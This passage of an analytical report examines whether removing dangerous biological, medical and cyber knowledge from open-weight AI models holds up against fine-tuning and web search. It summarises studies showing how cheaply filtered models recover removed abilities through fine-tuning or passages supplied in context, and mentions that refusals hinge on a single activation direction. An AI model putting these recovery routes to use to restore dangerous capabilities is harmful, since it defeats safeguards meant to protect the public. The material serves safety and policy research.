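Every model in the table still recovered quickly. Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts small, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. They also kept fine-tuning the two largest models well past that point and tested them on medical questions. The DETER models continued to score below those with document filtering, but by the end they did no worse than the models with token removal.

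### Comparing the studies

Ratios within each study are more reliable than comparisons of token counts across studies. With document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model recovered the removed knowledge after 0.12 million tokens, while Shilov's model of about the same size needed 85 million, roughly 700 times as many.

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of reference model. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, and they measured its loss on PubMed articles. A filtered model trained directly on PubMed can quickly catch up with a reference model that never specialised in it. Shilov's reference model was harder to match because it had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, the kind of text the team then tested it on. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that made each model recover fastest.

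Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal resisted fine-tuning almost nine times as well as document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters. But Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about two at 1.03 billion parameters, with a different filtering rate.

All of these models are small compared with current open-weight releases. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few documents the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool put in its context.

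### Protein and DNA models

Some open-weight models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, trains on the amino acid sequences of proteins and can help predict how a mutation will affect one. Developers usually publish these models with open weights and have preferred to safeguard them by filtering the training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, did not train on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This omission made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its results on other proteins.

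Neither release shows how long the safeguard lasts, because outsiders have no unfiltered version of either model to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own pairs of models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Only one model in each pair had viral proteins in its training data.

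Filtering again had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the correlation rose by almost the same amount, 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

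The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences it had left out, and on average they recovered the performance they had lost to filtering on both tests it tracked. The most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They also found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for text.

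Permitted data also restored part of the ability. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. An ordinary research user could therefore recover some of the removed ability without meaning to.

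In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson fine-tuned the published 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on a small dataset of viruses related to the excluded ones. The model's predictions also improved on the excluded type. The fine-tuning took 50 steps and less than an hour on a single H100.

Wei and colleagues also found that, before any fine-tuning, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as one that read the activity of an unfiltered protein model. They conclude that some of the knowledge was never removed. The comparison is loose, though, because the protein model was different and much smaller. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have done better than either. The predictions were also poor, with a correlation of only about 0.2, which the researchers consider far too low for reliable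 misuse.

The two studies seem to disagree about how far a model's knowledge of one virus carries over to others. Wei and colleagues report that training on related viruses was enough, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving some virus families out of training mostly affected those families. Both could be right if knowledge carries over between close relatives but not distant ones. Proposals to restrict access to the most sensitive sequence data would achieve less if a model could learn the same thing from public data on related viruses.

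A web search cannot easily replace what filtering takes from these models. A search engine can return published measurements, but the models' main use is predicting what nobody has measured. Some newer protein models, however, fetch related sequences and use them as extra input. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may work less well on those models, but they did not test any.

### The price of computing time and the price of data

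Computing time is cheap in all of these studies. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in Deep Ignorance would cost about $50, based on roughly ten hours at $5 an hour on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor. They assume that the 17 hours on two processors that O'Brien's team reported was the total for all four of its runs. If each run took that long, each would cost about $170. In either case, the fine-tuning restored only part of the removed knowledge.

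Casper and colleagues similarly doubt that developers can make models tamper-resistant enough for computing cost alone to be a meaningful barrier. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, they write, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The cost of data is much less certain, because none of the estimates includes the work of finding, checking and preparing the texts. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but may not be for other kinds of model. PubMed was an equally easy source for the medical studies. The WMDP papers that O'Brien and colleagues used were also already collected, though downloading them requires registration.

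Someone without such a collection would have to build one, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck this is. Maiwald and colleagues say some people currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model even if they have the data.

### Why a search tool avoids the cost

Fine-tuning happens before anyone asks a question, so the person doing it does not know which facts the model will need and trains it on everything they have. A search tool runs after the question arrives and only has to find text that answers it, without a training run or a collection of documents. The open-book results in Deep Ignorance suggest that one short passage can be enough.

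The WMDP collection shows the difference in scale. O'Brien's team fine-tuned on its 24,453 papers twice over, for a total of about 305 million tokens:

305,000,000 ÷ 2 = 152,500,000 tokens in the collection

152,500,000 ÷ 24,453 ≈ 6,200 tokens per paper

A context window of 128,000 tokens can hold about 20 papers of 6,200 tokens each. To answer a question from one paper, the model has to process only those 6,200 tokens and the question, whereas the fine-tuning required processing hundreds of millions of tokens.

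In Glarou and Jaggi's medical results, training on 0.10 million tokens undid document filtering in the largest model, and training on 2.09 million undid DETER. At 6,200 tokens per paper, those are about 16 and 340 papers. A search tool could fetch 16 papers in a few minutes. Undoing DETER would require a person to train on about 320 more papers than undoing document filtering, but a search tool would have to fetch the same number of pages to answer a question in either case.

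The whole WMDP collection does not fit in a context window, however. A window of a million tokens would hold about 160 of the papers, or 0.7%. A random 160 would almost certainly not include the paper that answers a given question. The search tool therefore has to find the right papers, and how well it does so depends partly on the query.

Choosing the right document matters more when a task needs several. If each search finds the right document 90% of the time, independently of the others, a model that needs ten different documents will find all of them only 35% of the time (0.9^10). This figure is only an illustration, because real searches are not independent and a model can try again after a failure. But good results on single questions are not enough to predict how well a model would do on a long task.

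### Knowing what to ask

In the invented Kellmoor example, the model could search for the town's name because the question contained it. But suppose the local potters called the glaze "harbour dip", and the only page with the recipe used that name. A model that had read the potters' letters in pretraining might search for "harbour dip" at once. A filtered model would probably search for "Kellmoor blue glaze" and could miss the page.

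The model might still find the answer if it can search repeatedly, because the travel blog could mention the local name, which the model could use in a second query. A missing term may therefore require only an extra search or two. A bigger problem arises when neither the user nor the model realises there is something to look up, for example that the clay needs treatment before it will take the glaze. The model then doesn't search for it, and nothing in the results shows that a step is missing.

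Knowledge stored in a model's weights also helps when a search fails, as it did in the system that Lewis and colleagues built. A model without the relevant knowledge has nothing comparable to fall back on.

### Judging what comes back

Search results include mistakes and outdated pages, and someone who knows a subject can often spot them. Rathi and Radford's experiments give some indirect evidence about whether a filtered model could. They trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to see what distinctions the models had learned. The classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well from the filtered models' activity as from the unfiltered model's, but they did worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

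Rathi and Radford think that filtered models learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar text but learn little about the differences within the unfamiliar part. If the same is true of search, such a model might recognise that a page is about the removed subject but judge poorly whether it is the right page. Their models were small, though, and none had a search tool.

The filtered models' closed-book answers also suggest that they had lost more than isolated facts. When Rathi and Radford asked them common health questions, the models used medical words but almost always used them wrongly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A fetched page can correct that error, but a page for doctors may not help much, because it is written for readers who already know what a cyst is.

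The effect probably depends on how much the developer removes. O'Brien's filters targeted a narrow part of biology, and the models could still use an abstract on it, but Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine. Removing more should make retrieved pages harder for the model to use, but it also makes the model less useful to people with ordinary questions.

A model that lacks knowledge of a field might also be fooled by false information. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false papers, and in one version the errors were meant to escape people outside the field. The experiment does not show how a model would treat such a paper in its search results. But a filtered model would have little in its weights to check the paper against, and would have to compare it with other pages.

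Removing a model's knowledge could make misuse easier to detect in a hosted service. Rathi and Radford suggest that an advanced filtered model would have to reason at length in writing about a subject it does not know, which would give the provider's classifiers more text to examine and make them harder to evade. A person who runs the model at home has no such classifiers, so the extra reasoning would only make the model slower.

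### Unwritten skill and unpublished material

Some of what a project requires is not on the web. An experienced potter can tell from the colour of the flame that a kiln is too hot, but may never have written down how. Laboratory work depends on similar practical skill.

A search tool cannot find knowledge that nobody has written down, but removal deserves little credit for this limit, because it can only remove what the training data contained. Unwritten knowledge was not in the pretraining data, so an unfiltered model would lack it too, except for what it could infer from related texts. The same is true of unpublished material such as a company's internal reports.

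Removing knowledge has some benefit when the training data included material that search cannot retrieve. A website may have closed since the developer copied it, or a document may be behind a paywall. An unfiltered model might recall parts of such a text, but a filtered model could neither recall nor retrieve it. The difference is likely to be small for well-known facts, which appear in many places, and larger for obscure ones.

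### Working without a connection

A filtered model that runs offline can draw only on its weights and whatever documents the user has saved. This might matter to someone who avoids online searches because they leave records with the search engine.

Saving the documents in advance solves most of the problem. Lewis and colleagues used a stored copy of Wikipedia with about 2.1 billion words, more than ten times the size of the whole WMDP collection. Someone who had gathered enough papers to fine-tune a model could put the same papers in a searchable index and skip the training.

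The offline user has to collect the documents beforehand, without knowing exactly which questions will come up. This brings back the work of finding good data, which a live search tool avoids, but the user still doesn't need the computation or expertise that fine-tuning requires.

### The comparison between ignorant and competent models

It is still unclear how much worse a filtered model with a search tool performs than an unfiltered one with the same tool. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems for open-weight models and call for studies that compare "domain-ignorant" and "domain-competent" models, both with retrieval, on complex real-world tasks. Such studies would test their suspicion that a model is worse at searching on a subject it does not know.

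The Deep Ignorance test covers only the easiest part of the comparison, because the models did not have to write a query, reject a bad source or notice a missing step. Prior knowledge seems most likely to help with those tasks.

A more informative test would give a filtered and an unfiltered version of a model the same live search tool and a task with many steps in a harmless subject, such as working out a complete treatment plan from the medical literature. It would record each model's queries, the pages it relied on and its final result. Both models would have to be large enough to use a search tool well, and pretraining two such models is expensive. The models from Rathi and Radford and from Glarou and Jaggi could provide matched pairs, but they have under two billion parameters and are probably too weak for the task.

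The result could also depend on the user. If an expert writes the queries and checks the sources, the model's missing knowledge may hardly matter. A beginner would rely on the model to do both, so a filtered model might help a beginner much less than an unfiltered one would.

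## Arguments for publishing unlearned models

People who favour publishing a model after removing dangerous knowledge from it make four main arguments: the model cannot help with what it does not know, it adds little to the documents and models people already have, removal makes misuse harder for people with little skill, and vetted professionals can use a complete version while everyone else gets the reduced one. A search tool weakens some of these arguments more than others. The second would apply equally if the developer had removed nothing.

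### A model that does not know

Most safeguards try to stop a model from using knowledge it has. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this suppression can plausibly work only when users reach the model solely through interfaces the developer monitors, and a downloaded model has no such interface. Removing the knowledge requires no supervision after release. A jailbreak cannot extract a recipe that the weights do not contain, and neither can training away the model's refusals.

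A second developer has published evidence that removal works. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch without it (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Filtering preserved the model's beneficial abilities but reduced its lead over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by only a third.

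The argument from inability has two premises:

1. The model does not know how to do a certain harmful thing.
2. A model that does not know how to do something cannot help anyone do it.

A search tool makes the second premise false. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance scored close to chance from memory but much higher when given an abstract to read. So removing the knowledge supports only the weaker claim that the model cannot help from memory.

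In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, suggests that developers may be able to remove some knowledge without harming the rest. Its theory is that much biological knowledge consists of particular protocols, conditions and results, which a model learns from specific documents because it cannot work them out by general reasoning. If so, a developer can remove this knowledge by leaving those documents out of the training data, but a search tool can bring it back by fetching them, if they are public. If a capable model can work the facts out for itself, removal fails even without a search tool. The company mentions this second possibility and treats the whole matter as an open research question.

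A developer could remove more knowledge, so that the model cannot understand a dangerous page even when it finds one, but the model would then lose much of its value to science. A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff later explained publicly why the company had decided against filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had a small effect on the model's abilities. Removing more had mixed results, and a filter broad enough to work would probably have removed much of the biology and chemistry that scientists need. Anthropic also tried filtering what its models found with their tools, but did not think this gave enough protection. It prefers classifiers that check conversations, but a developer cannot impose these on a model that people have downloaded.

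The explanation included no figures and did not describe the filters, so it is hard to weigh against the published experiments. For example, it is unclear whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless biology texts, as O'Brien's team did. It is also unclear whether Anthropic measured factual knowledge or the ability to carry out long tasks.

O'Brien (2026), Deep Ignorance's lead author, has since written that filtering training data is not enough to protect open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the missing knowledge in the context. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. In his view, a robust safeguard would prevent a model both from learning the dangerous subject and from reasoning about it in context, and nobody yet knows how to build one. He also worries that his paper was too optimistic, because it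 emphasised what filtering could do more than how it could fail.

### What people can already get

A developer can also argue that a release matters only for what it adds. Let E be everything that people can already use, including search engines, textbooks and other open-weight models, and let M be the new model. If R stands for the expected harm with a given set of tools, then:

marginal risk = R(E + M) − R(E)

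If dangerous documents are already online, and other downloadable models can already read them, the difference may be close to zero.

Deep Ignorance makes an argument of this kind when it remarks that a person could use the search tool directly. The argument is convincing for the Kellmoor glaze, because the recipe is on one page of a museum's website and a person who finds the page can read it.

The formula does not depend on what the developer removed. If E already contains an equally capable model, M adds almost nothing whether or not its developer filtered the training data, so a developer who relies on this argument alone has no reason to remove anything.

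This argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from inability. If a model adds little for someone who can look a fact up, removing the fact from the model achieves little. If remembering the fact is dangerous because the model can explain it and apply it to the user's problem, the model can do the same with a fact from a search result. A developer can consistently make both arguments only about facts that are hard to find by searching.

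The claim that the model adds little was also more plausible when O'Brien's team wrote the footnote. O'Brien now says he based that judgment on the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, he had AI agents running his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he can write code himself. His experience is with software and Anthropic's hosted models, so it provides little direct evidence about biology or open weights. But it shows that a model can greatly help someone who already has the tools and skill to do the work.

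The same could be true of research with a search engine. Suppose the Kellmoor recipe were scattered over ten sources, some in old trade journals and some in foreign languages, and two of them were wrong. A person could still find and compare them, but it might take weeks. A model that searches, reads, discards the bad sources and puts the steps in order would save most of that time. It would help most when the person lacked the knowledge to do this at all. The marginal risk then depends on how well the model finds and combines documents, an ability that removing knowledge is not meant to affect.

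Other open-weight models are a stronger baseline than a search engine, because they can do this work too. But each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small additions can add up to a large one, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

### Making misuse harder for less able people

Removing knowledge from a model might be worthwhile even if it does not stop a skilled attacker. Few people have the skill or patience to fine-tune a model on a dangerous subject, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a similar point about removing safeguards in general. If most people who might misuse a model give up at the first obstacle, a safeguard that only delays an expert could still prevent some harm.

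Using a search tool avoids most of the difficulty of fine-tuning and is not an attack. Some developers train their open-weight models to browse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and advertise how well the models do with tools. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI says its latest open-weight model scores 70% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A ready-made program for running such a model may include web search that needs no setup.

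Removing knowledge from a model probably still slows beginners somewhat, because they rely on the model to write search queries and judge the results. This is the most plausible argument for removal in an open-weight model, although nobody has measured the effect.

A beginner who wants the removed knowledge can download a different model. How much removal hinders misuse depends on the best open-weight model that still has the knowledge. If it is just as capable, removal delays a would-be misuser only by the time it takes to download that model. One developer's removal therefore matters only while its model would otherwise be better at the dangerous subject than any open-weight model that still has the knowledge, or if most developers remove the same knowledge.

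Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, including its reinforcement learning tasks, and kept its general coding skills. Moonshot AI announced the model in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. On the company's own test, which requires a model to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

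The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the model still solved four out of five, and it did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, also an open-weight model. People who download models therefore have a better hacking tool than before, though a worse one than they might have had without the removal. No outside group has verified the scores. O'Brien called the results weak and worried that news coverage would make readers think the company had solved the problem. Others who replied to him disagreed. One doubted that companies that advertise data filtering publish models strong enough to matter, and another asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

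A search tool may restore less of a model's removed hacking knowledge than it would in biology, since browsing rarely helped gpt-oss with hacking puzzles. Exploiting a flaw is more like a skill, which a model learns by practising on many tasks and cannot get from a single web page. Fine-tuning might restore that skill, however, and Metro Libre reports that Moonshot AI's licence allows users to modify and fine-tune its model.

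### One version for vetted users and another for everyone

A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two copies. One copy would go through the usual final stages of training and become the general model. The other would continue pretraining on the documents that the filter had removed, and the developer would offer it only to registered users, such as biologists whose employers had confirmed their identities. In an open release, the developer would publish the weights of the general model and keep the other copy on its own computers.

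The arrangement addresses the main objection to removing a lot of knowledge, which is the harm to science. Few people need advanced knowledge of dangerous biology, and those who do could still get it, so the developer could remove far more from the published model than it otherwise would.

A search tool narrows the gap between the two versions, though. The value of vetting depends on how much better the full version does at a dangerous task when both versions can search. If the difference is small, someone who fails the vetting can get nearly the same help from the published model. The difference would probably be larger after a broad removal than after a narrow one, but a broad removal would also make the published model less useful to students, doctors and others with ordinary questions. Search also helps honest users, such as a vaccine researcher who gives the reduced model papers it was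 not trained on. Search therefore makes removal less harmful to science, but also less effective as a safeguard.

Another problem is that the developer makes the full version by training the reduced model on the missing documents. Anybody who downloads the reduced model can do the same with whatever documents they can collect, so the developer's procedure is a form of tampering. The developer's only advantages are better data and perhaps more computing power.

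Vetted users also lose out if the developer only hosts the full model. A laboratory that wants to run the model on its own machines to keep its data confidential cannot do so. Giving the laboratory a copy would help, but a staff member could leak it, and then anyone could get the full model.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access gradually instead. A developer could first let a limited group use a hosted model, then open it to everyone with monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Vetted defenders could use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. Before publication, the developer could also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor use and withdraw access.

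Thinking Machines says that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness, but it sells such a service and so has an interest in saying this. It accepts that fine-tuning access allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access. The stages apply to a complete model as well as to a reduced one. The weights stay on the provider's computers until the last stage, so the provider can filter its own search results until then. Publishing the weights ends the provider's control over filtering, whatever the earlier stages revealed.

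A more radical alternative is to stop training general models on every subject. According to one of O'Brien's posts, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked the AI Security Institute at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 why models need to learn everything when a government department might only want one for a specific task. A narrow model would be easier to contain, but it would be a poor substitute for the general open-weight models that people now download.

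### The dilemma about monitoring

Critics of filtering have a more general objection. Suppose that a developer could remove dangerous knowledge perfectly, without affecting anything else the model knew. A model with a search tool could still find the knowledge and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer would have to monitor the model while people used it, or train it not to use dangerous pages. The critics argue that this creates a dilemma:

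- If these measures are good enough to stop the model from using what it finds, they would also stop it from using what it remembers, so removal is unnecessary.
- If they are not good enough, the model can use what it finds, so removal is insufficient.

The first half of the dilemma assumes that the measures work nearly perfectly. Real monitoring makes mistakes, and two imperfect safeguards can be better than one. Suppose that a host's monitoring misses 5% of dangerous answers, and that a model without the knowledge finds a good enough page half the time. If the two are independent, the chance that one attempt succeeds is:

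without removal: 1 × 0.05 = 5%

with removal: 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

These figures are invented, but they show why a host might want both. Removal would also protect against someone who stole the weights, at least until they connected the model to a search tool.

With a downloaded model, the user decides whether to monitor anything, so the chance that monitoring misses a dangerous answer is 100%. In the same example, one attempt succeeds half the time with removal, compared with every time without it. But the user can try again with different queries, and nobody will close the account. After five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

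1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Real attempts are not independent, and repeated searches will not find a page that does not exist. If the knowledge is on the web, however, removing it from the model mostly means that the user needs more attempts.

Removing knowledge from an open-weight model can be worth doing even though it is not enough to prevent misuse. Removal makes the model harder to misuse without a search tool, and may also make it harder to misuse with one, particularly for beginners.

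The developer could also train the model not to use dangerous pages, and the effects of this training would remain in the released weights. If they could survive tampering, the first half of the dilemma would apply to open-weight models too. A model that could not process a subject would not benefit from remembering facts about it, so the developer would not need to remove them. Circuit breaking is an attempt at this, but O'Brien writes in his summary of Deep Ignorance that none of the defences his team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. He urges open-weight developers to invest heavily in tamper-resistant safeguards, though he expects the research to be difficult.

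### The dispute over gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 led to a dispute about whether the benefits of an open-weight model with filtered training data outweigh the harm it may cause. One AI safety researcher who tentatively supported the release guessed that it would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism but save more lives than that in the longer term. This figure is an expected value, so it could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that killed two million people. The researcher thought the number of additional deaths would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer publishing such models, since some of the harm would happen anyway with other companies' models.

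The same researcher estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would turn out to have met OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk, and a 35% chance for o3. If there was a one-in-three chance that OpenAI had wrongly classified o3 as below that threshold, showing that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 would offer limited reassurance.

The researcher guessed that OpenAI's filtering had probably done very little, because the model's biology scores did not seem lower, but gave a 40% chance that the effect was large. The argument for the release therefore depended on the expected benefits rather than the filter, especially the benefits for safety researchers outside the large companies, who can study and modify a model only if they have its weights.

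Some critics thought the estimate of harm was too high. One argued that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on standard tests, that it did worse than smaller models from other companies on less familiar tests, and that it invented facts so often that tools would not help it much. On this view, it posed almost no risk because it was not very capable. If so, the filter and the search tool made little difference to the risk.

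A critic with laboratory experience thought the tests could not settle the question because they measure only what a model can write. Work with cells and viruses also depends on manual skill, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. So a high score might not mean much danger, and the tests could not show how much the model helped in practice.

Another complaint was that OpenAI could have described its filter in far more detail without giving away trade secrets.

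Nobody in the dispute derived the figures from data, and the estimate of 2,000 deaths is a guess that could be many times too high or too low. It differs from the claim of almost no risk mainly because the two sides disagreed about how capable the model was, so they could have agreed about the filter and still disagreed about the release.

The benefits are hard to total, but there are examples. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could examine open weights. They found, for instance, that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. O'Brien adds that open-weight models could supply safety researchers with AI labour if access to hosted models becomes scarce.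 Removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model would not affect most of this work, which is an argument for publishing the model without that knowledge rather than publishing none.

### How developers justified their releases in 2026

Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, mainly because it concluded that their weights would probably not add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It based this conclusion on its own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and versions of the models that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These versions offered no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks compared with other open-weight models.

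Thinking Machines says that finding its model only matches existing ones is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling was easier to use for harm because it handles images and audio and is easy to customise. It expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier. It has not yet said what evidence would stop a release, but plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. It tested how the models behaved with tools in general, but in explaining its decision it does not discuss what a user could do by connecting the model to a search tool.

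Reflection AI used the same kind of argument for Beam. Under its framework, a rating of "Limited" means that a model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat, compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection AI gave Beam this rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

The safety filters that the company describes applying to Beam's pretraining data did not target dangerous knowledge, so Beam is not an unlearned model. Its test results are consistent with this. Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. The 13 open-weight models in the comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%.

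Reflection AI's trial with 20 beginners compared Beam only with Kimi K3, so it also measured something narrower than marginal risk. To estimate the risk Beam adds, the trial would have needed one group with a search engine and the existing models, and another with the same tools plus Beam. It had no group without AI and no group with web search. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the median score in both was zero.

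Beam did have web search in one biology evaluation, which tested whether models could get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. It averaged 27.9%, eleventh of the 13 models, and Kimi K3 came first with 46.2%. Most models relied mainly on the screening tools stored on the test machine, though some looked up methods online. The company did not repeat the task without web search, so it is unclear how much web search contributed to the scores. The task involved only ten DNA sequences, and nobody ordered or made any DNA.

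Moonshot AI did make knowledge removal part of its case for publishing. It says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Thinking Machines and Reflection AI applied a different standard. The absolute frontier includes the best hosted models, whose providers can monitor their use, so an open-weight model can be well behind it and still be the most capable hacking tool that anyone can run without supervision. Comparing a release only with other open-weight models would reveal this, but it would also allow any model, filtered or not, that was no better than the last one.

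None of the three companies has published a comparison of a filtered and an unfiltered model that both had web search.

### Assessments by governments

Government institutes have focused on how capable open-weight models are and how far they trail hosted ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot AI's filtered model. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this field as of June 2026. In 41 attempts at one set of tasks, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, the most serious outcome, though the most capable models sometimes did.

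The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned against complacency, because the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

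The delay gives defenders some time to repair their systems before anyone can run an equally capable model without supervision. It could grow if the developers of the best open-weight models all removed the relevant data. Moonshot AI's own figures suggest that removal made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable than it would have been, but not that removal stopped open-weight models from advancing.

According to The Indian Express, draft Chinese export rules from October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment. If such rules covered model weights, a Chinese company that removed cybersecurity data might find it easier to publish a model abroad. Regulators would then need to decide whether to test the model as released, or with the tools and further training that users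 could add.
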